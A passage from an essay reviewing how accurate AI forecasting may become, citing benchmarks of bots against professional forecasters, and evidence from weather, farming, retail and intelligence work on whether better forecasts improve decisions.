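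*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives a different reason for doubt: geopolitical data are hard to quantify, and it is often unclear which past cases resemble the present one. These problems are bigger for statistical models than for language models, which can read the news directly.

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), who once led US counterintelligence policy, adds that politics is harder to predict than weather because governments react to one another's moves. This is a good reason not to expect perfect forecasts, but it doesn't show that human forecasts are already close to the best possible.

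The 2026 benchmarks don't yet settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right. Bots have roughly tied with professional forecasters, and the prediction allows for a tie. The benchmarks also mix geopolitics with finance and other subjects, and none of them tested AI against a team of trained people using software. But the bots went from far behind the professionals to level with them in about a year, and their progress showed no sign of slowing before they drew level. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be fairly clear by July 2027 and decisive by July 2028.

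Daniel Reeves has argued that forecasts will stop improving near the human level. In a 2010 study Reeves co-wrote, the typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models on sport, and 6% smaller on film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games uncertain. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. Metaculus's professionals beat that baseline by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions, so geopolitics must be more predictable than sport.

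The post then estimates how accurate AI forecasts might become by analogy with how far markets beat simple models, how far the elite team Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters, and how far chess computers beat grandmasters. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI would on average assign it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy.

Those gains are larger than they sound. If half of such events happen and the AI is well calibrated, its expected Brier score is (1 − *m*)/2, where *m* is its average forecast for the events that happen. At 54% the score is 0.23 and at 62% it is 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. Even the smallest gain is close to the 0.025 gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench, though that gap was measured on different questions. The estimates are rough. The post describes some of its inputs as napkin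 maths, and we can't infer from chess how predictable elections are. The post puts the chance that AI will go far beyond people at about 70%.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since shifted their attention from AI's capabilities to how organisations use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents.

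Answers to forecasting questions can be checked, which favours Epochal's training plan. Its plan to help people decide is less promising, because good decisions also depend on asking the right question. A board that asks whether a turnaround manager would save the company may never ask whether to sell it, and no scoring rule rewards a model for raising the better question.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Under present rules, an accurate forecast that a drug will work wouldn't remove the need for a trial, though it could help a company choose which drug to test. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still argues that AI's effects will be slow unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.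 AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that advanced AI will spread quickly once it exists.

### Evidence from weather, shops and spies

The best evidence that accurate forecasts improve decisions comes from weather. In *Fatal Errors* (2023), Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine compared deaths in the United States with twelve years of temperature forecasts. More people died when the weather was more extreme than forecast, and forecasts that were too extreme didn't save lives to offset those deaths. They estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year.

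*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig et al., 2024) describes a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages. Farmers in some of the villages got an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Those who got a worse forecast than they had expected planted less land, and those who got a better one spent more on things like seed and fertiliser. These are umbrella decisions, because planting doesn't affect when the monsoon arrives.

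Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where software used sales data to decide what each shop should stock. Letting the company's merchants overrule the software reduced profits by nearly 6%. However, the merchants improved on the software's decisions for products whose sales were still growing, where past sales are a poorer guide.

Evidence from intelligence work is mostly about accuracy. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review, reports that new forecasting methods have outperformed highly trained analysts. It suggests that even small gains could matter greatly in national security, which is plausible but isn't a measured result. Brenner's examples show two ways a forecast can fail to help. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union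 had put no offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Even a forecast of a 10% chance that missiles were there might have justified a flight. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence had ample evidence that Egypt was about to attack and didn't believe it. He might have dismissed a more accurate forecast too.

People make better forecasts with AI's help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Those whose model offered its own predictions were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that didn't. One of the models was deliberately overconfident, and it helped too, so participants may have gained from talking the questions through as well as from the advice.

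The evidence on decisions is less encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, working with people tended to worsen its results. Epochal's customers will be in that position if its model becomes superhuman.

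Decision-makers may also lose something by not making the forecasts themselves. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares a ready-made forecast to an essay that a language model has written for a student. However good the essay is, the student hasn't done the thinking. A planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to work through what might happen, and Harford cites research that found taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. Epochal could find out how much this matters by giving some managers its forecasts, asking others to make their own first, and comparing how their decisions turn out.
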